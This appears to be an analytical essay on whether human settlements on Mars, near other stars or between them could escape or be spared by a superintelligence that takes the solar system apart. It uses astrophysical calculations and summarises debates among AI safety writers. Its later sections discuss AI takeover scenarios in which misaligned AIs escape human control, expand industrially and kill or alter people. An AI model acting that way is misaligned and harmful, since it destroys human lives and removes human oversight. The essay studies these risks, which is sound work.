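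Waste heat would then become the main difficulty. Taking the Sun apart in 10,000 years would require about 3,100 times its present power output. If only 1 per cent of that power became heat near the Sun, Mars would receive about 32 times as much heat as it does now and would average around 500 K (227 °C). If the work were spread over a million years, the same 1 per cent would warm Mars by only about 15 K. Rapid star lifting could therefore kill a city on Mars with heat long before the loss of the Sun's mass had much effect.

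Feynman suggested blowing the Sun apart instead. Self-copying machines would hover in its atmosphere for a few hundred thousand years, collecting helium-3 and nitrogen-15, which fuse more easily than ordinary hydrogen. They would drop an Earth-sized ball of this fuel into the Sun's centre, where it would explode, stirring up the interior and bringing more fuel to the surface. That fuel would go into a second bomb, about the size of Uranus, which would destroy the Sun.

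If the Sun's mass spread out evenly in all directions, about 3,000 tonnes of gas would pass through every square metre at Mars's distance, and no settlement there would survive. But the second bomb looks too weak. Even if it had the mass of Uranus and were pure helium-3, it would release about 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules, roughly a twentieth of the energy needed. Feynman admitted that part of his calculation was a wild guess.

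### What would happen to the planets

As a star loses mass, its gravity weakens and its planets drift outward. In *The Great Escape* (2011), Veras, Wyatt and colleagues studied this process in dying stars. If the star loses mass slowly and the gas leaves the system, the star's mass multiplied by the planet's average distance stays constant. A planet's orbit would double in size if a star like the Sun lost half its mass over 100 million years.

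"Slowly" means slowly compared with the time the planet takes to go round the star. Veras and colleagues measure this with an index:

*Ψ* = (*α* / 2π) × (*a* / *μ*)^(3/2)

Here *α* is the mass lost each year and *μ* is the star's remaining mass, both in units of the Sun's present mass, and *a* is the planet's distance in AU. The simple rule works while *Ψ* is far below 1. For Mars, *Ψ* is about one hundred-millionth when the machines lift mass at the speed limit. Even if they kept up that rate, *Ψ* would reach 1 only when about 0.2 per cent of the Sun remained. At that point, according to *The Dynamics of Planetary Ejection* (2026), a planet's orbit starts to change shape and grow very rapidly.

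*Giant branch planetary systems* (2024) explains that a planet on a circular orbit escapes if its star loses more than half its mass almost at once. Distant comets escape more easily because they take so long to complete an orbit. If machines removed the Sun over 10,000 years, comets beyond about 1,600 AU could start to escape. This might barely affect settlers living inside one, since they would already be getting almost no sunlight.

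The loss of light would matter much more to a planet than its wider orbit. Universe Today reports that a star with a third of the Sun's mass would give off only about 1.5 per cent as much energy. Because the planet would also be farther away, the sunlight reaching it would be proportional to the star's brightness multiplied by the square of the star's mass. If brightness scales with the fourth power of mass and no swarm blocks the light, Mars would change as follows.

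| Share of the Sun's mass left | Mars's distance from the Sun | Sunlight reaching Mars, compared with today | Average temperature of Mars | Shortest time to get there using sunlight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.54 AU | 94% | 207 K | 320,000 years |
| 90% | 1.69 AU | 53% | 179 K | 4 million years |
| 50% | 3.05 AU | 1.6% | 74 K | 73 million years |
| One third | 4.6 AU | 0.14% | 40 K | 270 million years |

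However, lifting at the speed limit would freeze Mars while the Sun still had nearly all its mass. The swarm would take all the Sun's light, and the energy would stay in the lifted gas instead of radiating away as waste heat, so Mars would cool towards 25 K. If the system used half the Sun's output for lifting and released the rest as heat, Mars would average about 177 K.

### How gentle star lifting could help

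The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually make Earth too hot for life. Removing some of its mass would lower the pressure in its core and slow its burning, so a modest amount of star lifting could keep Earth habitable for longer.

Scoggins and Kipping estimated how much mass a civilisation would need to remove from the Sun to keep Earth's sunlight constant. They used computer models of how stars of different masses age to find when each would give Earth as much light as the Sun does now. This gave them the mass the Sun should have at each age. The Sun would need to lose about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, roughly the amount of hydrogen it fuses in that time. This would extend its hydrogen-burning life from about 10 billion years to 16 billion if the gas left the solar system. If the gas stayed inside Earth's orbit, the orbit would not widen, and the Sun could burn hydrogen for 20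 billion years.

Harry instead simulated the Sun itself with MESA, a program that calculates how stars evolve. Starting from the present, he added 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year to the Sun's natural mass loss until hydrogen made up 1 per cent of its core. He attributes this rate to Scoggins and Kipping, although it is about two and a half times theirs.

| Harry's simulation | Without star lifting | With star lifting |
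|---|---|---|
| Earth leaves the habitable zone | 1.7 billion years from now | 9.2 billion years from now |
| The Sun finishes burning hydrogen in its core | 4.7 billion years from now | 5.1 billion years from now |
| The Sun's mass at that point, compared with today | 100% | 87% |
| Earth's distance from the Sun at that point | 1 AU | 1.15 AU |

Earth would stay much longer in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. But the Sun would burn hydrogen for only 0.4 billion extra years in Harry's simulation, compared with at least 6 billion in Scoggins and Kipping's estimate. The estimates probably differ because, as Scoggins and Kipping acknowledge, they treated the lightened Sun like a star that had always been light. The real Sun's core has already used much of its hydrogen, and removing gas from the surface does not replace it. Harry's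 simulation includes that history, so its estimate of the Sun's lifespan is probably better.

Harry's faster rate could make Earth uncomfortably cold, though. When the core ran out of hydrogen, the Sun would be 12 per cent dimmer than today and Earth would be farther away, so it would receive about two-thirds of its present sunlight. Without a stronger greenhouse effect, Earth's average temperature would be around 260 K (−13 °C).

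Gentle lifting would need only a small swarm of collectors. Harry estimates that it would take about 1 per cent of the Sun's output, a loss that would barely affect a Mars city, and that the collectors would need 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass.

An indifferent system might also remove matter from the Sun to save fuel, but it would have no reason to stop at a brightness that suited people. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that removing matter ten times as fast as their basic rate would use at most a third of the Sun's energy output and could eventually turn the Sun into a red dwarf, a small, dim star that burns for trillions of years. Sandberg liked the idea of dividing bright stars into many red dwarfs, because bright stars waste much of their matter and energy. Planets would freeze unless someone moved them closer or heated them, but removing nine-tenths of the Sun would take about nine billion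 years at Scoggins and Kipping's faster rate.

### Why the planets would go first

A builder short of metal would have little reason to start with the Sun. Elements heavier than helium make up only about 1.4 per cent of its mass. If machines had to lift all the gas, each kilogram of these elements would take about a million times as much energy as a kilogram from Mars. Even if the machines sorted the gas in the Sun's atmosphere and left the hydrogen and helium behind, as Feynman proposed, each kilogram would still take about 15,000 times as much energy as one from Mars. Mining the Sun makes sense mainly for a builder that wants hydrogen and helium, or has already used up the planets.

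Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the stages in a similar order. In one of their imagined futures, demand for computing first heats Earth and turns it into a planet powered by fusion. Star lifting begins only in the next phase, and the path requires sacrificing Earth's biosphere. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would take decades or perhaps centuries to build. Removing the first tenth of the Sun would take another four million years, even with all the sunlight the swarm could collect.

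## A settlement at another star

Settlers trying to escape a superintelligence could leave the solar system. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light years away, about 270,000 times as far as Earth is from the Sun. A colony there would have its own starlight, and a Dyson swarm around the Sun could not shade or heat it.

JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts disasters by how far they can spread. Distance protects people from a nuclear war, which stays on one planet, and from a supernova, which harms only nearby stars. But self-replicating machines could follow settlers across the galaxy, even without targeting them. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the first civilisation to travel between stars would probably destroy the others without noticing, as a construction crew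 demolishes an anthill, and that one rogue AI could do the same.

### The plan to reach every galaxy

Each probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan carries a replicator, the part that copies itself. They had no design for one, so they estimated its mass by analogy with nature. An acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into an oak tree, so they assumed that 30 grams would be enough for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a 1980 design.

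A fixed launcher, such as a long barrel of magnetic coils, would accelerate the probe. The probe would need rocket fuel only to stop, but that fuel would make up nearly all its weight.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Probe's mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
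| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes a complete swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into power and a launcher that wastes half of that power. It covers two probes for every galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest speed.

A second launch would then send slower probes to the stars of the Milky Way, while probes arriving in other galaxies did the same there. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the machines to take over nearly every star within two or three generations of replicators. They give no energy figure for this second wave, but it can be calculated using their method. A fusion-braked probe flying at 10 per cent of light speed would weigh about 100 grams. The swarm would need about a fifth of a second to collect the energy to send one to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars. At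 50 per cent of light speed, it would need 18 minutes.

### Why few stars would escape

In many older models, settlers reach a star, build up an economy and then send ships to nearby stars. If many colonies never send anyone further, the expansion can leave large empty regions, and a colony in one of them would be safe. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that such gaps can also arise because some worlds are more habitable than others, but suggests that habitability matters less to machines.

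Launching probes directly from one place removes most of the gaps, because reaching a star doesn't depend on first reaching its neighbours. A star escapes only if every probe aimed at it fails. If nine probes in ten failed and the system sent 100 to each star, about one star in 38,000 would escape. The launch at 10 per cent of light speed would need 18 seconds of the swarm's output.

That calculation assumes the failures are independent. A design flaw that appeared only after centuries in space could disable every probe on a long route, although the system could correct the flaw and launch again.

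### The race to Proxima Centauri

A colony ship travelling at 10 per cent of light speed would take about 42 years to reach Proxima. A probe at 80 per cent would take a little over five, so it could leave up to 37 years after the settlers and still arrive first. If *d* is the distance in light years, and *v* and *w* are the speeds of the ship and the probe as fractions of light speed, the probe can overcome a head start of

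*d* × (1/*v* − 1/*w*) years

Choosing a more distant star makes the race harder for the settlers, because the probe has longer to catch up.

| Destination | Ship's flight at 10% of light speed | Probe's flight at 80% | Head start the probe can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years | 42 years | 5.3 years | 37 years |
| Barnard's Star, 6 light years | 60 years | 7.5 years | 52 years |
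| A star 100 light years away | 1,000 years | 125 years | 875 years |

If the settlers' ship left on the day machines began dismantling Mercury, a probe launched when the work finished 31 years later would still reach Proxima about six years before the ship. The system could launch sooner, because sending one 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years.

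The ship's assumed speed is already optimistic. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that reaching Proxima in 50 years would require travelling at 8.5 per cent of light speed, about 1,500 times the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. In Daedalus, a British design study from the 1970s, sending 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star without stopping required a fusion rocket of more than 50,000 tonnes. If a ship with the same exhaust speed had to reach 10 per cent of light speed and then brake, it would weigh about 430 times as much at departure as on arrival.

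Space planners already worry that later craft will overtake earlier ones. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since 1804. If that continued, a crew facing a 42-year flight could wait 15 years, fly twice as fast and arrive six years earlier. Heller mentions a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt in which travellers take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find that people who left later have already settled it. Travellers overtaken by a superintelligence might find no people there.

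*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) points out that later, faster craft eventually stop overtaking earlier ones, because nothing can travel faster than light. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could overtake a settlers' ship flying to Proxima at 80 per cent only if it left within about a year of the ship. But reaching even 80 per cent would take far more energy than any settlers are likely to have.

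### What happens when a probe arrives

The replicator would probably land on an asteroid, set up solar collectors and start making copies of itself. In Rational Animations' video version of the plan, each probe eventually restarts civilisation at its new star, whereas an indifferent system's probes would do only the construction.

Proxima is a red dwarf that gives off about 0.16 per cent as much energy as the Sun. At the light intensity and collector weight that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed for Mercury, a full swarm there would weigh about 2.6 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a quarter of the mass of Ceres. Growing from 30 grams to that mass takes 73 doublings. If the industry doubled every six and a half months, as in their Mercury plan, building the swarm would take about 39 years. Doubling once a year would take 73 years, and doubling every three weeks would take about four.

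If a probe left the solar system on the same day as the colony ship, it would have 37 years at Proxima before the settlers arrived. On the 39-year schedule, the settlers would find collectors covering about 6 per cent of the star, and the swarm would be complete just over two years later. They could not go elsewhere because braking would have used up their fuel. The swarm would orbit closer to the star than Proxima b, the planet in its habitable zone. A colony on that planet would therefore lose its daylight but still receive the swarm's waste heat, as Earth would if a swarm formed near Mercury's orbit.

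An established colony would get some warning. Light from a launch in the solar system would reach Proxima after 4.25 years, about a year before a probe travelling at 80 per cent of light speed. At 99 per cent, the warning would be 16 days. If the system built a swarm around the Sun first, the colonists would also see the Sun fade. They could try to destroy the replicator, but they would have to find a 30-gram machine among all the star's asteroids before it multiplied.

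The timetable depends heavily on how fast the replicator copies itself. The 500-tonne design would take 500 years to make one copy, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. Machines that slow would need about 24,000 years to build the same swarm, and a colony could live beside them for most of that time.

### Doubts about the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg name the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the braking rockets as the weakest parts of their design. The rockets look more doubtful. For fusion, they assumed an exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of light speed, while Bailer-Jones gives 3.3 per cent for Daedalus. The fuel needed grows exponentially as exhaust speed falls, so with Daedalus's exhaust speed, a probe that had to stop a 30-gram replicator from 80 per cent of light speed would weigh about nine billion tonnes instead of 14 tonnes.

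They also assumed that the rocket would consume its own engine as fuel until only the replicator was left. Nobody knows how to build such an engine, and laser fusion has so far released about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus required.

However, a slower probe would still reach Proxima first. At 20 per cent of light speed, a probe with Daedalus's exhaust speed would weigh only 14 kilograms. It would arrive after 21 years and could overcome a 21-year head start. Even if the engine and replicator together weighed a tonne, launching them at that speed would take no more energy than launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probe. The nearest stars would therefore be within reach even with poor rockets, although many distant galaxies would not.

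Dust is a similar case. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a probe that could survive an impact as powerful as a grenade blast and repair lesser damage. They gave it a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasted, to limit collisions. This is hard to believe for a 15-tonne probe, which at the density of water would be a rod 150 kilometres long. They also admitted that dust inside galaxies might make it necessary to launch from staging points outside the Milky Way, and that ten times as much large dust between galaxies would make it difficult to reach beyond the nearest ones.

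The flight to Proxima is much easier. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a probe would sweep up about 40 micrograms of dust per square metre of its front. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates the resulting erosion at about half a millimetre. Bailer-Jones reports simulations in which a centimetre of graphite or quartz stopped all but the largest grains at up to a tenth of light speed. No shield would stop those, so the system would have to send spare probes.

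Interstellar gas is a problem mainly for the fastest probes. Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, finds that the gas would hardly slow a probe but would strongly heat the front of one travelling faster than half the speed of light. This is another reason to expect probes to travel at less than 80 per cent of light speed.

The most basic doubt is that nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that perfect copying is unnecessary if machines can repair themselves, scavenge parts and carry spares. A heavier replicator would also be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a single probe with a 500-tonne replicator would need only four minutes of the swarm's output, even though the full launch to other galaxies would take 11,400 years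 instead of six hours. Surviving the trip to Proxima may be the easier part, since Voyager 1 has worked for nearly 50 years.

### How a colony might escape notice

Armstrong and Sandberg thought that probes spread across the galaxy would miss very few civilisations, and that those few would probably live at remote times or in unusual places. The probes might still miss a human colony for several reasons.

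**The expansion stops early.** In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) suggests that technology reaches a plateau and that civilisations give up exploring once each new star teaches them little. They may also fear that their probes will turn on them. A limit on technology would also stop a system that wanted matter and energy instead of knowledge, but a lack of new discoveries would not. Ivliev describes an argument by the astronomer Sergey Popov that rational AI may see no point in expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that an AI would still spread as insurance against disaster, though slowly and quietly. His example is 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, which would take ten million years to cross the galaxy and use few resources when they arrived. A colony might survive alongside such probes.

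The absence of any sign of self-spreading machines in the sky offers some support for the idea that expansion may stop early. In Kipping's model, machines spreading at 10 per cent of light speed would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced them. Either almost nobody has launched such machines or they don't spread as the model assumes. The first explanation wouldn't reassure settlers, since humanity could be the first to build them. An early stop is possible, but settlers could do nothing to bring it about, and every ambitious system that people built would have to stop early.

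**A builder might send probes to richer systems first**, choosing bright stars with many planets before dim ones like Proxima. But Proxima puts out enough energy in about a millionth of a second to launch a fusion-braked probe at half the speed of light, so this preference would affect the order in which the builder reaches stars more than which stars it skips. Settlers might gain time, though probably not permanent safety, by choosing a star with very little rock or metal around it, but they would need those materials too.

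**The colony lives between the stars.** A city of 100,000 people using 2 gigawatts of electricity would burn about two tonnes of fusion fuel a year. An icy comet 10 kilometres across could hold around 4.5 million tonnes of deuterium, enough for more than two million years. The city's waste heat would be so faint that a telescope a light year away, with a square kilometre of mirror, would catch only about 300 photons a second from it. A system hunting for people could find the city, but one mapping only useful stars might never look there.

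Settling between the stars is the most promising way to escape notice. The settlers would need working fusion reactors that burn deuterium, and with no prospect of help, they would have to make every spare part themselves and recycle nearly everything. A small comet would be a better home than one of the many planets that drift there, because a planet would be a much more attractive source of material for the machines. Even a comet would be safe only until the machines had a use for scattered ice.

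**The colony gets beyond the probes' reach.** The universe's expansion is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too far away for any probe to reach. Probes travelling at 50 per cent of light speed could reach galaxies up to about 4 billion light years away, and those at 99 per cent could reach about 13 billion. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that if groups flew apart at nearly the speed of light, some survivors could be permanently out of danger.

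A 37-year head start on equally fast probes would extend the settlers' reach by only a few dozen light years, so they would have to fly faster than the probes. Even with antimatter braking rockets, a ship that weighed 10,000 tonnes on arrival would weigh about a million tonnes at launch. Accelerating it to 99 per cent of light speed would take as much energy as humanity now uses in a million years, not counting the energy to make the antimatter. To supply that energy, the settlers would need their own Dyson swarm before they left.

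## Whether an indifferent system would pay the small cost of sparing a settlement

Settlers who could neither outrun a superintelligence nor hide from it would have to hope that it left them alone. Sparing them would require the system to give up some resources or accept some delay. For most settlements, the sacrifice would be so small that many people find it hard to believe a system with a whole star at its disposal would refuse.

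A strictly indifferent system would not give up even a few resources to spare a settlement, because by definition it gains nothing from people's survival. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence that escaped human control would be that indifferent. It might spare people if it cared about them slightly, or if someone else offered it something in return, since sparing them would take few resources.

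### The price in sunlight

Sunlight at a distance *d* from the Sun has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². A planet of radius *r* catches the light that falls on a disc with an area of π*r*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

*r*² / 4*d*²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Mars has a radius of 3,390 kilometres and an average distance of 228 million kilometres, so it intercepts 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Smaller settlements need far less sunlight.

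| What the system gives up | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Mars | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sunlight on one of O'Neill's largest cylinders, at Earth's distance | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 gigawatts of electricity for a Mars city of 100,000 people | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The figures for the planets assume a gap in the swarm that moves with each planet. Collectors would turn edge-on to let sunlight through as they passed between the planet and the Sun, then turn back.

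Keeping a fixed ring clear of working collectors along Earth's yearly path would be simpler, but most of the light coming through the ring would miss Earth. Earth is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ radians wide as seen from the Sun. A ring that wide covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere (half its width in radians), roughly 94,000 times as much as the moving gap. Every orbit around the Sun passes through the plane of Earth's orbit, so the builder couldn't clear the ring just by leaving collectors out. The collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing.

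Both calculations treat the Sun as a point of light, but it is 1.4 million kilometres wide. For people on Earth to see all of it, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. This gap would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a fixed ring of the same width would take up 0.7 per cent. Extra collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, so the unavoidable loss is still only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light.

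Either arrangement would need constant upkeep. A collector orbiting in Earth's plane at Mercury's distance would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days, and would have to stay edge-on to the Sun for about six and a half hours each time. If it broke down while facing the Sun, it would shade Earth on every pass. A swarm designed to spare Earth would gradually darken the planet if the system stopped clearing away broken collectors.

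A gap that let sunlight through would also leave Earth too hot. Earth would get its usual sunlight plus the swarm's infrared, roughly double the energy it receives now, and the waste-heat formula gives an average temperature of about 69 °C. To prevent this, the collectors would have to aim their heat away from the planet. Mars would reach only about −17 °C, which people in a sealed city could survive.

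### The price in material and time

A builder that wanted all the material in the four rocky planets would give up far more by leaving Earth or Mars in place than by leaving either planet in sunlight. Earth contains about half of that material, and Mars about 5 per cent. But the builder could spare the people and give up much less by moving them to a new habitat. Even at 1,000 tonnes a person, a habitat for 100,000 settlers would need less than a trillionth of Mars's mass.

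For a system that plans to spread to other galaxies, the main drawback of sparing a settlement is delay. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually control.

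A short calculation supports him. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, out to about 13 billion light years. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay brings that limit roughly one light year closer. This shrinks the reachable volume by about three parts in 13 billion, or about one galaxy. A month's delay would lose about a twelfth of a galaxy.

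Even though sparing people would take few resources, they could lose their surroundings. Greenblatt points out that a system that gives only slight weight to keeping people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

In the discussion under his notes, Greenblatt suggests that the factories might grow at full speed until they could build shelters, pause if necessary while the system moved people inside, and then continue growing. Saving Earth itself, by doing more of the building in space, would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one.

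Settlers might fare worse under the second plan, because a system that spared Earth by moving its industry into space would probably start with the Moon and Mercury, where some settlers might live. But a sealed city is already a kind of shelter. If it weren't standing on material the machines could use, supplying it with electricity and spare parts would take almost none of the system's resources.

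Sparing a settlement would also become a smaller sacrifice over time. Once probes had left for other galaxies, the Sun would be one of roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, and the superintelligence would lose far less by giving people the whole star than it would from the first month's delay. But the settlers would first have to survive the decades when the Sun was the only star it had.

### Why a small price might go unpaid

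Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) in reply to the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Mars's share to about $9. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't, because he has no reason to. Even if he spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

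In the discussion that followed, readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, about 0.06 per cent of his fortune. That fraction is more than a million times Earth's share of the Sun's light, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader replied that Arnault gives to causes of his own choosing, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that humanity would be one of a huge number of causes a machine might choose. Someone else pointed out that people would only be asking to keep what they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift.

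Arnault is a poor example of a rich man who gives nothing, but Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds. Being able to afford a gift doesn't give someone a motive to make it. He also notes that if a superintelligence did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

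Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. He compares the idea to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77, which would work only if Arnault couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. People who expect trade to save humanity often appeal to comparative advantage, so he gives an example in which it works. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country spends 26 hours making them and the other spends 50. If each does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they spend 25 hours and 45.

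But the stronger country might gain even more by taking the other's land, just as a swarm of solar collectors takes a planet's sunlight. Settlers on Mars could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to produce something the system valued more than what it could produce with the same light.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between mining asteroids and mining Earth, because it could do both. He says it would burn plants and animals for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Any it left would die when it enclosed the Sun and cut off their light. A city on bare Martian rock has very little to burn, so the loss of sunlight is the relevant part of the argument there.

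Soares also thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body.

### Whether a trace of kindness is likely

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought that an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, replied to the post. He wanted Soares to use numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference about people would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano argued that people would spend much more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

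Christiano expects some kindness in an AI because he thinks minds tend to end up with many untidy preferences. Having more of them makes it more likely that at least a trillionth of their weight goes to respecting the wishes of weaker beings. Humans, the one example available, do care slightly about animals that can't help or hurt them. Evolution put little pressure on humans to lose a preference that used so few resources, and training might put little pressure on an AI to lose one. AI models also learn from human writing, and they do better in training if they behave kindly.

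Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would want all the Sun's energy also depends on the idea that training would leave it with a jumble of goals. If that jumble is large enough to include a goal that can never be satisfied, it might well include a little kindness too.

Soares accepted that an AI might care slightly about something resembling people, but he doubted that this would help the people who exist. The AI might grant their wishes and let them ruin themselves. It might also replace them with a version it preferred, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to stop wild animals suffering. He thought that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, was "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

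Christiano replied that someone who wants to help a creature, and can talk to it, will normally notice that it doesn't want to die and try something else. Soares partly conceded, and moved towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and alter them to suit itself.

Christiano has the stronger argument about killing, because a wish to stay alive is one of the easiest to discover and respect. But neither side had evidence about what happens to a slight preference when a mind becomes vastly more capable, and whether an indifferent system would spare a settlement depends heavily on that.

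A settlement's survival would also depend on what kind of concern the system had for people. If it wanted every living person to survive, that would include the settlers. But if it only wanted humanity to continue, or liked having some people around, it could meet that goal with a single shelter on Earth and still dismantle Mars.

Another objection is that a system that cares slightly about something may not give it even a small share of its resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a system might slightly prefer people to be alive but more strongly prefer what it could do with more stars. By the earlier calculation, it would lose about eight billion stars by delaying a month.

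Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources even when that share is large in absolute terms. He thinks people have this, since even those who mostly want to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That describes people fairly, but an AI that cared only about how much of the universe it arranged to its taste would behave like the buyer of peaches.

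### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's notes put numbers on the whole dispute. They assume that misaligned AIs have already taken effectively all power, and they reach an estimate for industrial expansion in four steps:

1. There is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it.
2. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails to save people. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough.
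3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would overcome many of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 15.
4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves people's chances a little more.

He concludes that industrial expansion would have about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. He adds two other causes of death.

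| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 10% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered | 4% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average, including cases of extinction | 5% |

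Overall, Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. All these figures are judgements rather than measurements. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

The obstacles in the second step deserve more attention than the percentages, and one of them is impatience. If an AI valued resources 3 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it a quarter of 1 per cent of their value, more than 100 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. Even at a discount rate of about 0.001 per cent a year, the loss from a month's delay would be about a millionth. Greenblatt thinks that impatient AIs would be less likely to seize power and more willing to make deals with people. If so, impatience would make people safer before a takeover, but it would not protect them after one.

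A race between AIs would have a similar effect. If industry doubled every six and a half months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a system that paused for a month would leave its rival with 11 per cent more industry than it had. If industry doubled every three weeks, the rival would have about 2.7 times as much. Greenblatt expects the race to be fatal only if the AIs can't coordinate and each would have to give up a substantial share of resources to spare people. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

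The remaining obstacle is that the system might never act to spare the settlement. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a task that needs few resources takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial project might be better at this. A small settlement far from Earth would be especially easy to overlook, since sparing it would take separate arrangements for very few people.

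Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion under the notes, he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at around 35 per cent, and the chance of near-extinction at 25 per cent. He gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough about people to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to them. He thought compensation from outside was about 75 per cent likely to give them sufficient reason, provided that the AIs cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

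If those two chances were independent, they would combine to about 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure for small motives. Most of his optimism therefore depends on outside payment. If someone gives outside payment no weight, the same method puts the chance of mass death from industrial expansion closer to 70 per cent than to 25.

### Payment from outside

A superintelligence that expects to meet alien civilisations could keep people alive because some of those civilisations might reward it for doing so, or trust it more.

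More speculative versions don't require the two sides to meet. In acausal trade, two sides that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. The other side might be a distant civilisation, or humans in another branch of a quantum multiverse who kept control of their AI. An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for being kind.

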